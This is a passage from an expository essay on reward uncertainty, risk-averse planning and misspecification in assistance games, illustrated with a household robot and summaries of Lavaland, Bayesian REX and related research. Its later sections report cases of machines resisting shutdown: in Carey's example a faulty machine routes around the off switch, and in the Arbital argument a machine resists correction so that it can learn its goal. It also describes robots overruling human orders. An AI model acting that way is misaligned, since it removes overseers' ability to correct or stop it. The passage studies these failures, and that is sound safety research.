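In the off-switch game, the robot can always show Ruth its plan. In an unfamiliar situation there may be nobody to ask, or no time, and the robot has to act on the belief it already has. By Ramachandran and Amir's result, if the robot maximises average reward and will learn nothing further, the width of its belief makes no difference to what it does, so being very uncertain will not by itself make it careful.

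Suppose the robot finds a dirty painted bowl in the sink that it has never seen before. The dishwasher is quick but wears the paint, and washing by hand is slow but harmless. The robot considers three possibilities about what Ruth wants:

| What Ruth wants | Probability | Value of dishwasher | Value of washing by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just a clean bowl | 80% | 10 | 3 |
| A clean bowl with decent paint | 15% | 0 | 3 |
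| No damage at all, because she treasures it | 5% | −60 | 3 |

The dishwasher is worth 5 on average, so a robot that maximises the average uses it. It would do the same if it were certain the dishwasher was worth 5.

The robot can save the bowl in two ways. If Ruth is at home and asking her a question takes 0.5 points off the score, the robot can ask and then do whatever her answer favours, which scores 8.1 on average. It asks because her answer is useful information, which is also why it deferred in the off-switch game, and it doesn't need to be averse to risk. If Ruth is out, the robot will wash the bowl by hand only if it gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Its designers have to add this weighting deliberately, and it lowers the average score by 2 points per bowl.

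Bajgar and colleagues give a small example of the second route in a gridworld, a simulated map made of squares. Their learner had watched an expert whose path was consistent with one unvisited square being either good or bad. When the learner planned on the mean reward, it crossed the unknown square because crossing was worth 8.0 and going around was worth 5.2. When it used the same posterior but scored rewards at the mean minus two standard deviations, the value of crossing fell to 2.7 and it went around.

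Risk aversion doesn't help an agent that doesn't track its own uncertainty. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) compares two simulated agents that follow the same risk-averse rule. One keeps a set of plausible estimates for each square, and the other keeps only the estimate that best fits its data. The agent with a single estimate kept driving into a hazard until it had seen enough examples of it, while the agent with a set of estimates took the longer route even before it had observed a crash.

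### A stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to rewards that people write by hand. Alice, an engineer, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, and she writes and tests a reward with those in mind. After she deploys it, the robot comes to a patch of lava. She didn't design the reward for lava, so a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight in. The paper proposes that the robot instead treat the reward as evidence about what Alice wants, and interpret it in light of the environments she designed it for.

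They assume that a reward is a weighted sum, w·φ(ξ), where ξ is a route, φ(ξ) records its features (such as how many squares of grass it crosses) and w holds the weights. Alice's true weights are w\*, the weights she wrote down are w̃, and the environment she had in mind is M̃. The robot models her as a noisily rational designer, who is more likely to write a reward if it produces behaviour she would truly value in M̃:

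P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(E[w\*·φ(ξ)]/β)

The average is over the routes a robot would take in M̃ if it followed w̃. As in the earlier formulas, β measures noise here, so a higher β means a less reliable designer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the same model with the inverse quantity: their β multiplies the average instead of dividing it, and is higher for a better designer. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief about her true weights:

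P(w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) × P(w\*)

Suppose Alice could have written only two rewards, one that sends the robot around the grass and one that sends it across two squares of grass, and the routes are otherwise equally good. She writes the first. With β = 1, she would do this 88% of the time if each square of grass cost her 1, and 12% of the time if each were worth 1 to her. If the robot initially assigned these two possibilities equal probability, it now assigns an 88% probability to her disliking grass.

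Now suppose lava is equally likely to be worth −10 or +10 per square. M̃ contains no lava, so neither reward would have sent the robot across any. Alice's choice between them is therefore equally probable whichever value is correct, and the robot's belief about lava stays at 50–50. The robot learned about grass because Alice could have sent it across the grass and didn't, but she never had that choice with lava.

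Then the robot meets one square of lava on a shortcut that saves 4 points of travel. The average value of lava is 0, so a robot that maximises average reward takes the shortcut. A robot that plans for the worst case compares −6 for the shortcut with 0 for the detour and goes around. Inverse reward design supplies the uncertainty, but the robot avoids lava only because its designers also made it risk-averse.

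The exact posterior can't be computed for most problems, because the robot would have to find the behaviour that every reward Alice might have written would produce. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One compares her reward with a random sample of alternatives. The other treats the behaviour that her reward produces in M̃ as a set of demonstrations and runs ordinary IRL on them. The more reliable a designer the robot assumes Alice to be, the more demonstrations it uses.

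### The Lavaland experiment

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in simulated gridworlds called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The main measure was the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, including lava. In a second version, it had two sensors that always agreed during training. On the test maps, lava registered as grass on one sensor and as the target on the other. A robot that relied on the wrong sensor would head for the lava, but the robot using inverse reward design went to the target that both sensors detected.

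The harder versions had no lava indicator. Each type of terrain produced its own pattern across 50 noisy measurements, and the designer's reward was meant to give +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When the designer fitted this reward directly to 1,000 examples of the measurements, the robot still mostly avoided lava. It did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label a lava square as a target before the robot scored it. The paper gives the rates only in a bar chart. The designer was simulated, so the results don't show whether real designers make the random mistakes that the method assumes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list systematic errors as future work.

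The robot planned by drawing a sample of rewards from its posterior and choosing the route with the best worst case. Taking the worst case separately at each step worked better than taking it once for the whole route. A whole-route calculation needs a single sampled reward that is pessimistic about every type of terrain, and a limited sample may not contain one.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point to define what counts as cautious, and somebody has to choose it. If one action scores zero under every sampled reward, the robot will pick that action unless an alternative scores higher under all of them. Adding a constant to a feature can therefore change what the robot does, though it would make no difference to a robot that maximised the average reward. Measuring rewards from the starting state makes the robot stay put when it is very unsure. In Lavaland, measuring them from typical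 behaviour on the training map worked best, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps.

### Between the average and the worst case

Planning for the very worst case can make a robot useless. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, give the examples of a vacuum robot that won't touch a new patch of red flooring because it might be lava, and a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. They prefer a measure from finance called conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst share α of outcomes. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines it for a total reward Z as follows:

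CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_γ(Z) dγ

Here VaR_γ(Z), the value at risk, is the lowest value z for which the probability of getting z or less is at least γ. In the bowl example, the worst 10% of the robot's belief consists of the 5% chance of −60 and another 5% at 0, so the dishwasher has a CVaR of −30. Washing by hand is worth 3 in every case, so the robot washes by hand. As α grows, CVaR approaches the ordinary average, and when α is above about 71%, the robot would go back to using the dishwasher.

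If the loss were 6,000 instead of 60, the value at risk at 10% would still be 0, but CVaR would fall from −30 to −3,000. This sensitivity to the size of the loss is the main reason to prefer CVaR where rare disasters matter.

Brown and colleagues maximise a mixture of the two aims:

λ × average reward + (1 − λ) × CVaR

With λ = 1 the robot ignores uncertainty, and with λ = 0 it considers only the worst outcomes. Both settings were tested on a simulated factory machine whose parts are expensive to replace, and where neglect usually costs little but occasionally costs a lot. At λ = 1 the best policy was never to replace anything. At λ = 0, with CVaR taken over the worst 1%, the policy sometimes replaced middle-aged parts and always replaced the oldest ones. Values in between gave a slightly lower average reward but much better results in the worst cases.

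The reference point also affects how cautious a learner is. In another of their gridworlds, a demonstrator walked only on white squares, so the learner knew little about red ones. When the learner looked only at the worst 5% of total reward, it took a shortcut across a red square, because some of the plausible reward functions penalized white squares as well. When it measured its reward relative to the demonstrator's, it avoided red squares entirely, even though its posterior and its aversion to risk were the same.

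All of these methods depend on the posterior being wide enough. Suppose the robot had become overconfident about the bowl, and assigned a 0.5% chance to Ruth treasuring it, 1.5% to her caring about the paint, and 98% to her just wanting it clean. The dishwasher's CVaR at 10% would then be +5, and the robot would use it despite being as risk-averse as before. A strict worst-case planner does better in principle because it ignores probabilities. But if it draws 100 samples from this belief, there is a 61% chance that none of them is the reward under which Ruth treasures the bowl.

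*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to continuous movement and tested it under a distribution shift. A simulated robot arm learned from five comparisons between demonstrations, and no demonstration entered a certain region of the table. In the test, that region sometimes lay between the arm and its target. The posterior for the region's weight ranged from −1 to +1, with a slightly positive mean. An arm that planned on the mean reward spent an average of 13.5 out of 200 steps in the region, and the risk-averse arm spent 1.7. The risk-averse arm also spent slightly longer at the target (102.0 steps against 94.5), so caution did not reduce performance here. However, results varied a great deal between episodes and came from only three training runs.

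A machine's caution when it is uncertain about the reward is different from a person's aversion to risk, which the machine may have to learn. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, studied robots that move among people, where collisions are rare but serious. In preliminary experiments, a learning method that modelled people's tendency to overweight rare bad events recovered their rewards much better than one that modelled them as judging by averages. This makes the estimate of what people want more accurate, but it doesn't determine what the robot should do while the estimate is still uncertain.

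### Bounds on how badly a policy might do

Researchers can also use a posterior over rewards to check a policy before anyone runs it. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman et al., 2020) introduced a method for this called Bayesian REX and tested it on Atari games. Bayesian REX first trains a neural network to compress each game screen into 64 features. It then fixes those features and infers only the weight of each, using the Bradley–Terry rule and 12 ranked demonstrations. Because it never has to work out the best way to play, it can draw 100,000 rewards from the posterior in about five minutes on a laptop, while ordinary Bayesian IRL would need more than ten hours to draw one.

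To evaluate a policy, Bayesian REX calculates its average return under each sampled reward function and takes the fifth percentile of the results. If the posterior is right, there is a 95% chance that the policy's true value is at least that high.

Brown and colleagues tested a policy that does nothing in Beam Rider, a shooting game. It never scores, but it survives until the emulator stops after 99,994 steps, and the learned rewards gave it a tiny average credit at each step. Its mean predicted return was 102.5, well above the 57.6 of the best policy that played the game. Its lower bound, however, was −1,557.1, compared with 31.5 for the policy that played. Choosing by the lower bound instead of the mean would therefore have avoided selecting the policy that does nothing. The bounds also correctly ranked four human performances, including one in which the player moved and fired but tried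 not to hit anything.

Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball, gave a less happy result:

| Breakout policy | True score | Mean prediction | Lower bound | Lower bound after two more rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary partly trained player | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| Excellent player | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 289.1 |
| Does nothing | 0.0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −13.5 |

The excellent player had the worst bound. The best demonstration scored only 32, so no demonstration reached the top layers of bricks, and the learner couldn't rule out that hitting those bricks was bad. Brown and colleagues then added one run by the excellent player, ranked above the demonstrations, and one by the idle policy, ranked below them. These two rankings put the bounds in the right order by giving the learner information that no change in its risk aversion could have supplied.

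The bounds hold only if the features are good, the sampling has explored the posterior properly and the rankings are accurate. They are also percentiles, so they don't measure how bad the worst 5% might be.

### The price of caution

A risk-averse machine avoids what it doesn't understand, so it can miss good outcomes as well as dangers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which such a machine would avoid just as it would avoid lava. They expected that robots would eventually have to ask the designer follow-up questions instead of relying on avoidance.

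Increasing risk aversion doesn't always make a policy safer. In one of Javed and colleagues' navigation tasks, crossing a grey area was worth 5 on average but carried a 5% chance of a penalty of 500. Lowering λ, which increases risk aversion, made the robot take longer routes around the area, as intended. But at λ = 0, training became unstable, and the resulting policy had worse average reward and CVaR than the one trained at λ = 0.2. Training had concentrated so much on a few bad cases that the policy no longer handled even those well.

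An uncertainty estimate may also be a poor basis for caution. If it is a poor guide to danger, acting on it would make a robot more hesitant without making it safe. *UBP2* (2026) describes a system for simulated robot tasks, such as opening drawers, that seeks out uncertain situations during training because they are informative. Reversing this preference at test time, so that the robot avoided uncertainty, substantially reduced its performance on most tasks. The paper tentatively attributes this to the estimate being better at identifying where the robot could learn something than at identifying danger.

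### Assistance games at scale

The experiments so far involved a handful of features or a single player. AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant from Laidlaw and colleagues, is the best evidence that a machine can maintain a belief over a huge number of possible goals. Its neural network predicts which type of block belongs at each location and what the human will do next. A search procedure then tries sequences of actions and scores them by their average reward under those predictions.

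A standard learning algorithm failed at the same game. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Predicting the goal separately from choosing actions fixed this. Sixteen people built houses with different assistants and rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one.

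The results are much weaker evidence about confidence in new situations. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses. The assistant was not risk-averse, and any caution it showed came from being able to learn more. A correct block earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so judged by those points alone, placing a block is worthwhile whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. An assistant that was 70% sure when it should have been 60% sure would still place the block. Mistakes also did little harm, because either player could break a misplaced block. Laidlaw and colleagues measured how much of the house was finished and how much work the human had to do. Both measures can be good even if the assistant's probabilities are wrong.

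Theory is further behind. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for assistance games that repeat over many rounds. Over time, the human and the assistant earn at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, a widely doubted conjecture in complexity theory. The running time grows with the number of possible preferences, so the algorithms are too slow to use with 10⁴⁰⁰ of them. The guarantee also covers the total over many rounds, so one bad first encounter hardly affects it.

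### Three kinds of unfamiliarity

Whether any of these machines will be cautious depends on how a situation is unfamiliar. It may combine known features in a new way. Suppose everything Ruth has thrown out so far was both chipped and plastic, and the robot now finds a chipped china cup. Her past behaviour might show that the two features together add 2 points in favour of throwing something out, but not how to divide those points between them. Being chipped could be worth 2 points, 0, or even −1 if being plastic is worth 3. A posterior that keeps all these possibilities gives the china cup a wide range of scores, so a risk-averse robot will leave it alone. A single estimate that divides the points evenly gives the cup 1 point, with no indication that this score is uncertain. The same problem arose with the Lavaland sensors that had always agreed.

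A known feature may also take a new value, as when the lava indicator first switched on or the robot arm reached a region that no demonstration had entered. If a feature never varied in the evidence, the belief about it is just the prior. If Alice's robot had initially assumed that lava was worth between −0.1 and +0.1, even a worst-case planner would have crossed the lava to save 4 points.

If the feature did vary in the training data, the width of the interval depends on what shapes the model allows. Suppose the robot has watched Ruth stack up to four plates and learned that each extra plate is worth between 0.95 and 1.05 to her. If its model is a straight line, it will value a stack of 20 plates at between 19 and 21. This interval is wider than the one for four plates, but every value in it is strongly positive, and none reflects the possibility that the stack falls over.

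The third kind involves something the model cannot represent. If a new situation has the same features as a familiar one, φ(new) = φ(old), then w·φ(new) = w·φ(old) for every w, so the two situations have the same mean, worst case and CVaR. The classifier in Lavaland came close to this when it labelled lava as a target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a related failure, in which the robot detects a difference but cannot value it properly. If Lavaland had described terrain by red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would have matched what Alice wanted.

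Ruth's fridge contains the last jar of jam her mother made. The robot sees only a half-empty jar past its date, and it has seen Ruth throw away a hundred of those. It has no reason to ask her about this one because it already thinks it knows her answer. Making the robot more risk-averse would not change its behavior, because none of the reward functions it considers treats this jar differently from the others.

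## Confidence that is wrong without any attacker

The robot's mistake about the jam is a case of misspecification, in which a machine relies on a false assumption about what people might want or how they behave. More data cannot correct the mistake, because the machine interprets all the data using the same assumption. The machine may even become more confident in its mistake without anyone tampering with it.

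Suppose the robot wants to work out how often Ruth keeps food that is past its date. Its designers thought of two kinds of owner, one who keeps 5% of such food and one who keeps 50%, and the robot starts out thinking that Ruth is equally likely to be either. In fact she keeps 20%. If she keeps exactly one item in every five, the robot's beliefs develop like this:

| Items watched | Probability that she keeps 5% | Confidence that she doesn't want the next item | Share she really doesn't want |
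|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 80% |
| 20 | 74% | 83% | 80% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 95% | 80% |

The robot follows the rule "act without asking whenever you are at least 90% sure". After 20 items, it still asks Ruth about everything. After 100, it no longer asks, and a fifth of what it throws out is food she wanted, so it does worse than it did with less data.

Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another, and includes no test of whether any of them is good. The usual measure of how far a hypothesis is from reality is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

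D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x))

Here p(x) is how often each outcome really happens, and q(x) is how often it would happen if the hypothesis were true. The divergence is 0.140 for the 5% owner and 0.193 for the 50% owner. Both hypotheses are wrong, but the divergence is 0.053 lower for the 5% owner, so the odds in favour of that hypothesis grow by a factor of about e^0.053 with every item, without limit. A Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are all false will generally end up close to certain of the least wrong one. Small details can determine which one that is. If Ruth kept 25% of old food instead of 20%, then after 100 items the robot would be more than 99.99% sure that she keeps half.

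### A reward with the wrong sign

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) analyzes how a programming mistake affects the argument that an uncertain machine will accept correction. In Carey's game, a human's preference is equally likely to be θ = 0 or θ = 1. The machine isn't told which, but it can learn from her orders. Its reward function has a 10% chance of containing a sign error, and the machine assigns zero probability to such errors.

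| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, as the faulty machine scores it | 2 | 54 |

The faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the human orders, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. Its uncertainty about θ doesn't help, because orders that convince it that θ = 1 only make it favor the risky action more strongly. The error and the bad preference coincide in 5% of cases, where a loss of 50 lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95% add at most 1.45, so the human would do better not to switch the machine on.

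An off switch that the machine can ignore changes nothing, because the faulty machine assigns a higher expected value to continuing than to shutting down. Carey then considers a machine hard-coded to obey any shutdown order. The human can order the safe action and shut the machine down if it takes the risky one. Her payoff is 1 when the machine works and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9.

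This lasts until the machine finds a way to avoid the place where the button works. Because it would have to obey a shutdown order there, it plans a route around it, and the loss of 2.5 returns. Carey tried two patches. The first, a large reward for shutting down, makes the working machine shut itself down too, so nobody gains anything. The second compensates the machine for the reward it expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the machine's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly increases the reward, for instance because the machine can use the button's parts for something else.

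The theorems about the off-switch game don't cover this machine because they assume that its posterior is correct. Carey chose the numbers, so the example shows that such a failure is possible but is little evidence of how likely it is. Testing might also reveal a completely reversed reward, but a wrong prior would cause the same trouble and could be much harder to spot. Carey argues more broadly that people need an off switch most when something else has already gone wrong, so the switch shouldn't depend on the prior, the reward function and the list of actions all being right. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers could verify separately.

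### Missing and extra features

A designer can also get the sign right but forget something that people care about. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulated a noisily rational human who gives an order at each step and a robot that may follow it or do something else. The human valued each of ten possible actions by a weighted sum of ten features. A robot with the right model did better than one that always obeyed, because it learned to recognise the human's mistakes. It also became less obedient over time, until it followed only the orders that were best for the human.

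When the robot's model lacked some relevant features, the robot was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than a robot that always followed orders. When the model had extra, irrelevant features, the robot was more obedient than with the true model. It still did better than a robot that always followed orders, and eventually gained as much as it would have with the true model.

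Suppose Ruth tells her robot to put the bleach on the top shelf because her grandson is coming to stay. If the robot's model covers only effort and tidiness, the order looks like a mistake, since the bleach is easier to reach under the sink and looks no worse there, so the robot leaves it under the sink. A robot whose model includes a dozen more features, most of them useless, has more ways to explain the order and is slower to overrule it. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a model that is too complex.

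They also looked at what happens when the robot has the wrong β. A robot that acts on the maximum-likelihood estimate, the θ that makes her orders most probable without a prior, takes exactly the same actions as it would with the right β. The likelihood depends only on θ/β, so a robot that assumes twice the true noise estimates weights twice as large, which leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. If the robot acts on its posterior mean instead, the wrong β can change its actions, because the prior is fixed and β determines how much evidence it takes to outweigh it.

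This result protects the robot's choice but not its confidence, which depended heavily on β when Ruth reached for the tomatoes. In that example, a wrong β does no harm if the robot only has to pick a meal, but it could change the robot's decision about whether asking her is worthwhile.

### Options the human never had

What a choice reveals depends on what else the person could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she doesn't notice the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

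Suppose β = 1 and the robot thinks the flashy pack is equally likely to be worth 1 more or 1 less to her than the plain one. If the robot knew that she saw only one pack, her purchase would give it no evidence about her taste in packaging, and its probability that she prefers the pack she bought would stay at 50%. If it believes that she compared the two, one purchase raises that probability to 73%, and ten identical purchases raise it to more than 99.99%.

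Freedman and colleagues simulated this kind of error in four gridworlds with patches of lava. A simulated human picked the best route from one set of routes, and the robot interpreted her choice as if she had picked from another. When the robot's set contained only some of her routes, including the best one, it tended to be overconfident. When its set contained all of her routes and more, it tended to be underconfident, provided that the best route was open to her. The two errors had equal and opposite effects on performance, so the average effect across both was zero. Assuming that she had fewer options than she did can even help by luck, if it makes the robot more confident of something true.

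The worst cases arose when each set contained routes that the other lacked and the robot wrongly assumed the best route was available. The average loss in these cases was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7, compared with averages of about 0 and 0.23 for the two most closely related types of error. The median loss was zero in every group, so a designer could run many tests and see nothing wrong.

In one of these bad cases, the human had only two routes, both long and mostly through lava, and she took the one with slightly less lava. The robot didn't know about the other route, and thought she could have taken any of several shorter ones with less lava. To the robot, she seemed to have picked the worst route available. It applied Bayes' rule correctly and reached the opposite of the truth, concluding that she wanted to travel as far as possible through as much lava as possible.

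Freedman and colleagues mostly drew the sets of routes at random, which isn't how people's options differ in real life. They did test one realistic bias, in which the human considered only routes that ended at the goal because she took the word "goal" to mean that she had to finish there. The robot assumed that she had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. It learned badly as a result, although in this case it ended up underconfident. Like Milli and colleagues, they advise that a robot should assume people had too many options rather than too few. This can also go wrong, as it did when the peanut robot assumed that the shopper had considered an option she never noticed.

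### Wrong models of how people err

Real people also make systematic mistakes, which the noisily rational model leaves out. They may put too much weight on the near future, overestimate their control over events or be too optimistic. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with biases like these and had a robot infer their rewards with exact Bayesian updating. When the robot modelled a biased person as noisily rational, the results could be worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its prior.

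They scored the robot by its log loss, −ln P(θ | behaviour), where θ is the person's true reward. One set of tests had 64 possible rewards. If all of them start out equally likely, a robot that learns nothing gives the true reward a probability of 1/64, for a log loss of 4.16. A log loss above that means that watching the person has made the robot assign the true reward a lower probability than it started with. In one of their examples, a short-sighted person goes for a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. A robot that assumes she plans ahead infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much to her as the distant one.

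When the robot knew about a person's bias, it found some biased people easier to learn from than perfectly rational ones. In a simulated motorway merge with four possible preferences, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever they wanted, and the robot learned almost nothing from them. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead behaved differently depending on how much they valued speed, and the robot gave their true preference a typical probability of about 50%, up from 25%. In many cases, the robot did better than it did under the standard assumption even when it knew only the type of bias and not its strength.

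Theory gives less cause for comfort. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, supposed that a person's behaviour comes from her true reward R\* by some process g, while the learner assumes a different process f. The learner therefore settles on a reward R that satisfies

f(R) = g(R\*)

Calling f robust to this error mainly requires that every such R lie within a chosen distance ε of R\*. Much of their analysis used a distance that runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order. They concluded that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

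This doesn't contradict Chan and colleagues, because they averaged over particular simulated people, while Skalse and Abate wanted a guarantee for every reward function under consideration. An approximate model of human error may work well for most people and still fail badly for someone with particular preferences. I think the guarantee is the more relevant standard for a machine that decides by itself when to ask, but no realistic model of people is likely to meet it.

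Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018, as Skalse and Abate report, that a machine cannot recover both a person's preferences and her biases from a single set of behaviour just by preferring simple explanations. If Ruth throws out a cup, she may dislike it and be acting sensibly, or love it and be acting against her own interests. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so something else has to rule out the second explanation. People also change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for handling human error assume that a person's way of behaving stays fixed, and instead treats the person as still learning. If Ruth has just bought a complicated oven, her choices in the first week partly reflect which buttons she has found.

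Reward models for chatbots can be misspecified too. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a learned reward as a mixture:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

Suppose a learned reward scores an answer as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is how acceptable the answer really is, s is an irrelevant feature that happened to earn approval in the training data, and α is the weight on q. If s is a confident tone and α = 0.7, a careful answer with q = 0.9 and s = 0.3 scores 0.72, while a glib one with q = 0.7 and s = 1 scores 0.79. The paper constructs a case in which the reward looks predictive during training, yet training a model to maximise it lowers the share of acceptable answers.

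Such errors may also occur in only a small share of cases. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025), a theoretical working paper, describes two possible worlds whose true rewards differ only on the cases where the feedback is misleading. If those are 2% of cases and each mistake loses 20 points, the average loss is 0.4 points per case. A test against the same annotators' choices wouldn't reveal this loss, because their answers on those cases would also be misleading in the test.

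### Noticing that nothing fits

The robot that watched Ruth sort her old food had enough evidence to reject both of its hypotheses, but it only compared them with each other. If she tended to keep 5% of the food, she should have kept about 5 items out of 100, with a standard deviation of about 2. If she tended to keep half, she should have kept about 50, with a standard deviation of 5. She kept 20, which is about seven standard deviations from the first prediction and six from the second.

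Milli and colleagues built a check of this sort for missing features. A robot that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate will follow a person's first order if some set of weights would make that order the best one. Their robot therefore obeys every order during a trial period and checks, for each one, whether an estimate based on that order alone would also have led it to obey. If the answer is often no, people are giving orders that wouldn't be best under any weights its model allows, so the model is probably missing something and the robot keeps obeying. If the answer is nearly always yes, the robot starts to act on its own estimate. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when they weren't.

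Carey found that a machine can pass the test and still act badly afterward. This can happen when a person keeps choosing a good action over a bad one, but the machine's software treats them as the same action and always performs the bad version. The machine predicts the person's orders perfectly, so it passes the test and then keeps performing the bad action. For example, if the good action was shutting down, the machine will never shut down.

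Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, had a robot infer β instead of assuming it. The robot keeps a joint belief b over the reward parameters and the noise, and updates it after each human input u:

b′(θ, β) ∝ P(u | θ, β) × b(θ, β)

If one θ explains what the person did, the robot infers that she wants θ and chooses fairly precisely. If her choices look very erratic under every θ, she more likely cares about something missing from the robot's model. The robot can then stop and ask, or ignore the input instead of inferring the wrong preferences from it. The likelihood depends only on θ/β, so the robot must fix the length of θ to distinguish strong preferences from careful choices. Bobu and colleagues define β inversely, so in their notation a low value signals a poor fit.

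In a test of the method on a real robot arm, which is rare in this field, twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's model had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, the method reached the right answer with high confidence in 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which wasn't one of the model's features, the method spread probability almost evenly over the possible answers and inferred that the model fit the demonstrations very poorly.

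When the experimenters then changed the starting position, some people who were protecting their clothes also happened to keep the cup away from the laptop, and the robot became confident that they were protecting the laptop. The method can also raise false alarms. When people were asked to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula favoured lowering it to table height at once. Their sensible demonstrations therefore looked like noise to the robot, which needed several of them to work out what they wanted.

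In a further study, twelve other people pushed the arm to correct it as it moved. When the correction concerned something outside the robot's model, such as the angle of the cup, the robot that estimated the fit ended up significantly closer to the desired motion than one with a fixed β. When the correction concerned a feature in the model, there was no significant difference. Participants also reported less unintended learning. The robot still didn't learn to hold the cup upright, but it avoided drawing false conclusions about the table. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) takes the next step by having robots ask people for targeted explanations to recover a reward they have got wrong.

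Bobu and colleagues warn that detection gets harder as the robot's model gets richer, because a flexible model can nearly always fit a single input in some way. This conflicts with the advice to include extra features. A richer model is less likely to omit something that matters, but if it does, the robot needs much more varied evidence to detect the omission. Poor fit can also only appear in situations that have already occurred. Ruth had thrown away every one of a hundred old jars of jam, so the robot's model of her fitted perfectly until it reached her mother's jam.

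### Fully updated deference

These errors all bear on a dispute about whether uncertainty can keep a very capable machine under human control. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on AI alignment in the online encyclopedia Arbital, argues that it can't. The article starts with a machine that is unsure which of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, is right. Each function scores every possible outcome, and no outcome scores well under all three.

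The machine believes that people tend to act on whichever function is right. It begins to pursue U₁, sees its programmers heading for the off switch and concludes that U₁ is wrong. U₂ and U₃ are now equally likely. Suppose a compromise between them would score 50 out of 100 under either one, while people left to themselves would score 60 under the right one. Then shutting down is the better choice, as in the off-switch game.

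But the machine has another option. It can avoid being switched off, study people until it knows whether U₂ or U₃ is right, and then pursue that one. This also assumes that the machine can learn more by observing, and that it is better than people at achieving a goal once it knows the goal. If it could reach 95, resisting now and learning later would beat shutting down by 35 points. It doesn't have to finish learning before it resists, because it can foresee that it will learn.

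The proposal still fails if the right utility function is impossible to observe. The machine has a reason to defer only if people's behaviour depends on that function, and if it does, the machine can learn from that behaviour. Once it has learned all it can, it will average over any remaining uncertainty and behave as if it had one fixed goal. Arbital's last premise is that for any prior people now know how to write down, this goal would be far from what they really value. The machine would then resist correction when people most needed to correct it.

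A defender of uncertainty can answer by separating the last premise from the rest. Suppose the prior gives some probability to what people truly want. If the machine then resists shutdown because it expects to do better for them, either it is right and they lose nothing, or it is mistaken because it holds a false belief. More capable machines should have fewer false beliefs about the world. On this view, the argument adds nothing new about deference and only restates the danger of a bad prior and the practical difficulty of building machines that are good at both acting and judging uncertainty.

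The rejoinder accepts most of this analysis but draws a different lesson. Many people wanted machines to accept correction as a safeguard because they expected the prior to be wrong. Deference that works only when the prior is good enough doesn't provide that safeguard. Somebody still has to write down a learning procedure that reaches the right answer given unlimited evidence. Uncertainty might still be useful for a while if machines remain far from that limit, or if the science of human behaviour improves quickly enough to keep their models adequate. A commenter in the online discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* doesn't find fully updated deference very compelling, but agrees that uncertainty about utility matters only while there is still something to learn.

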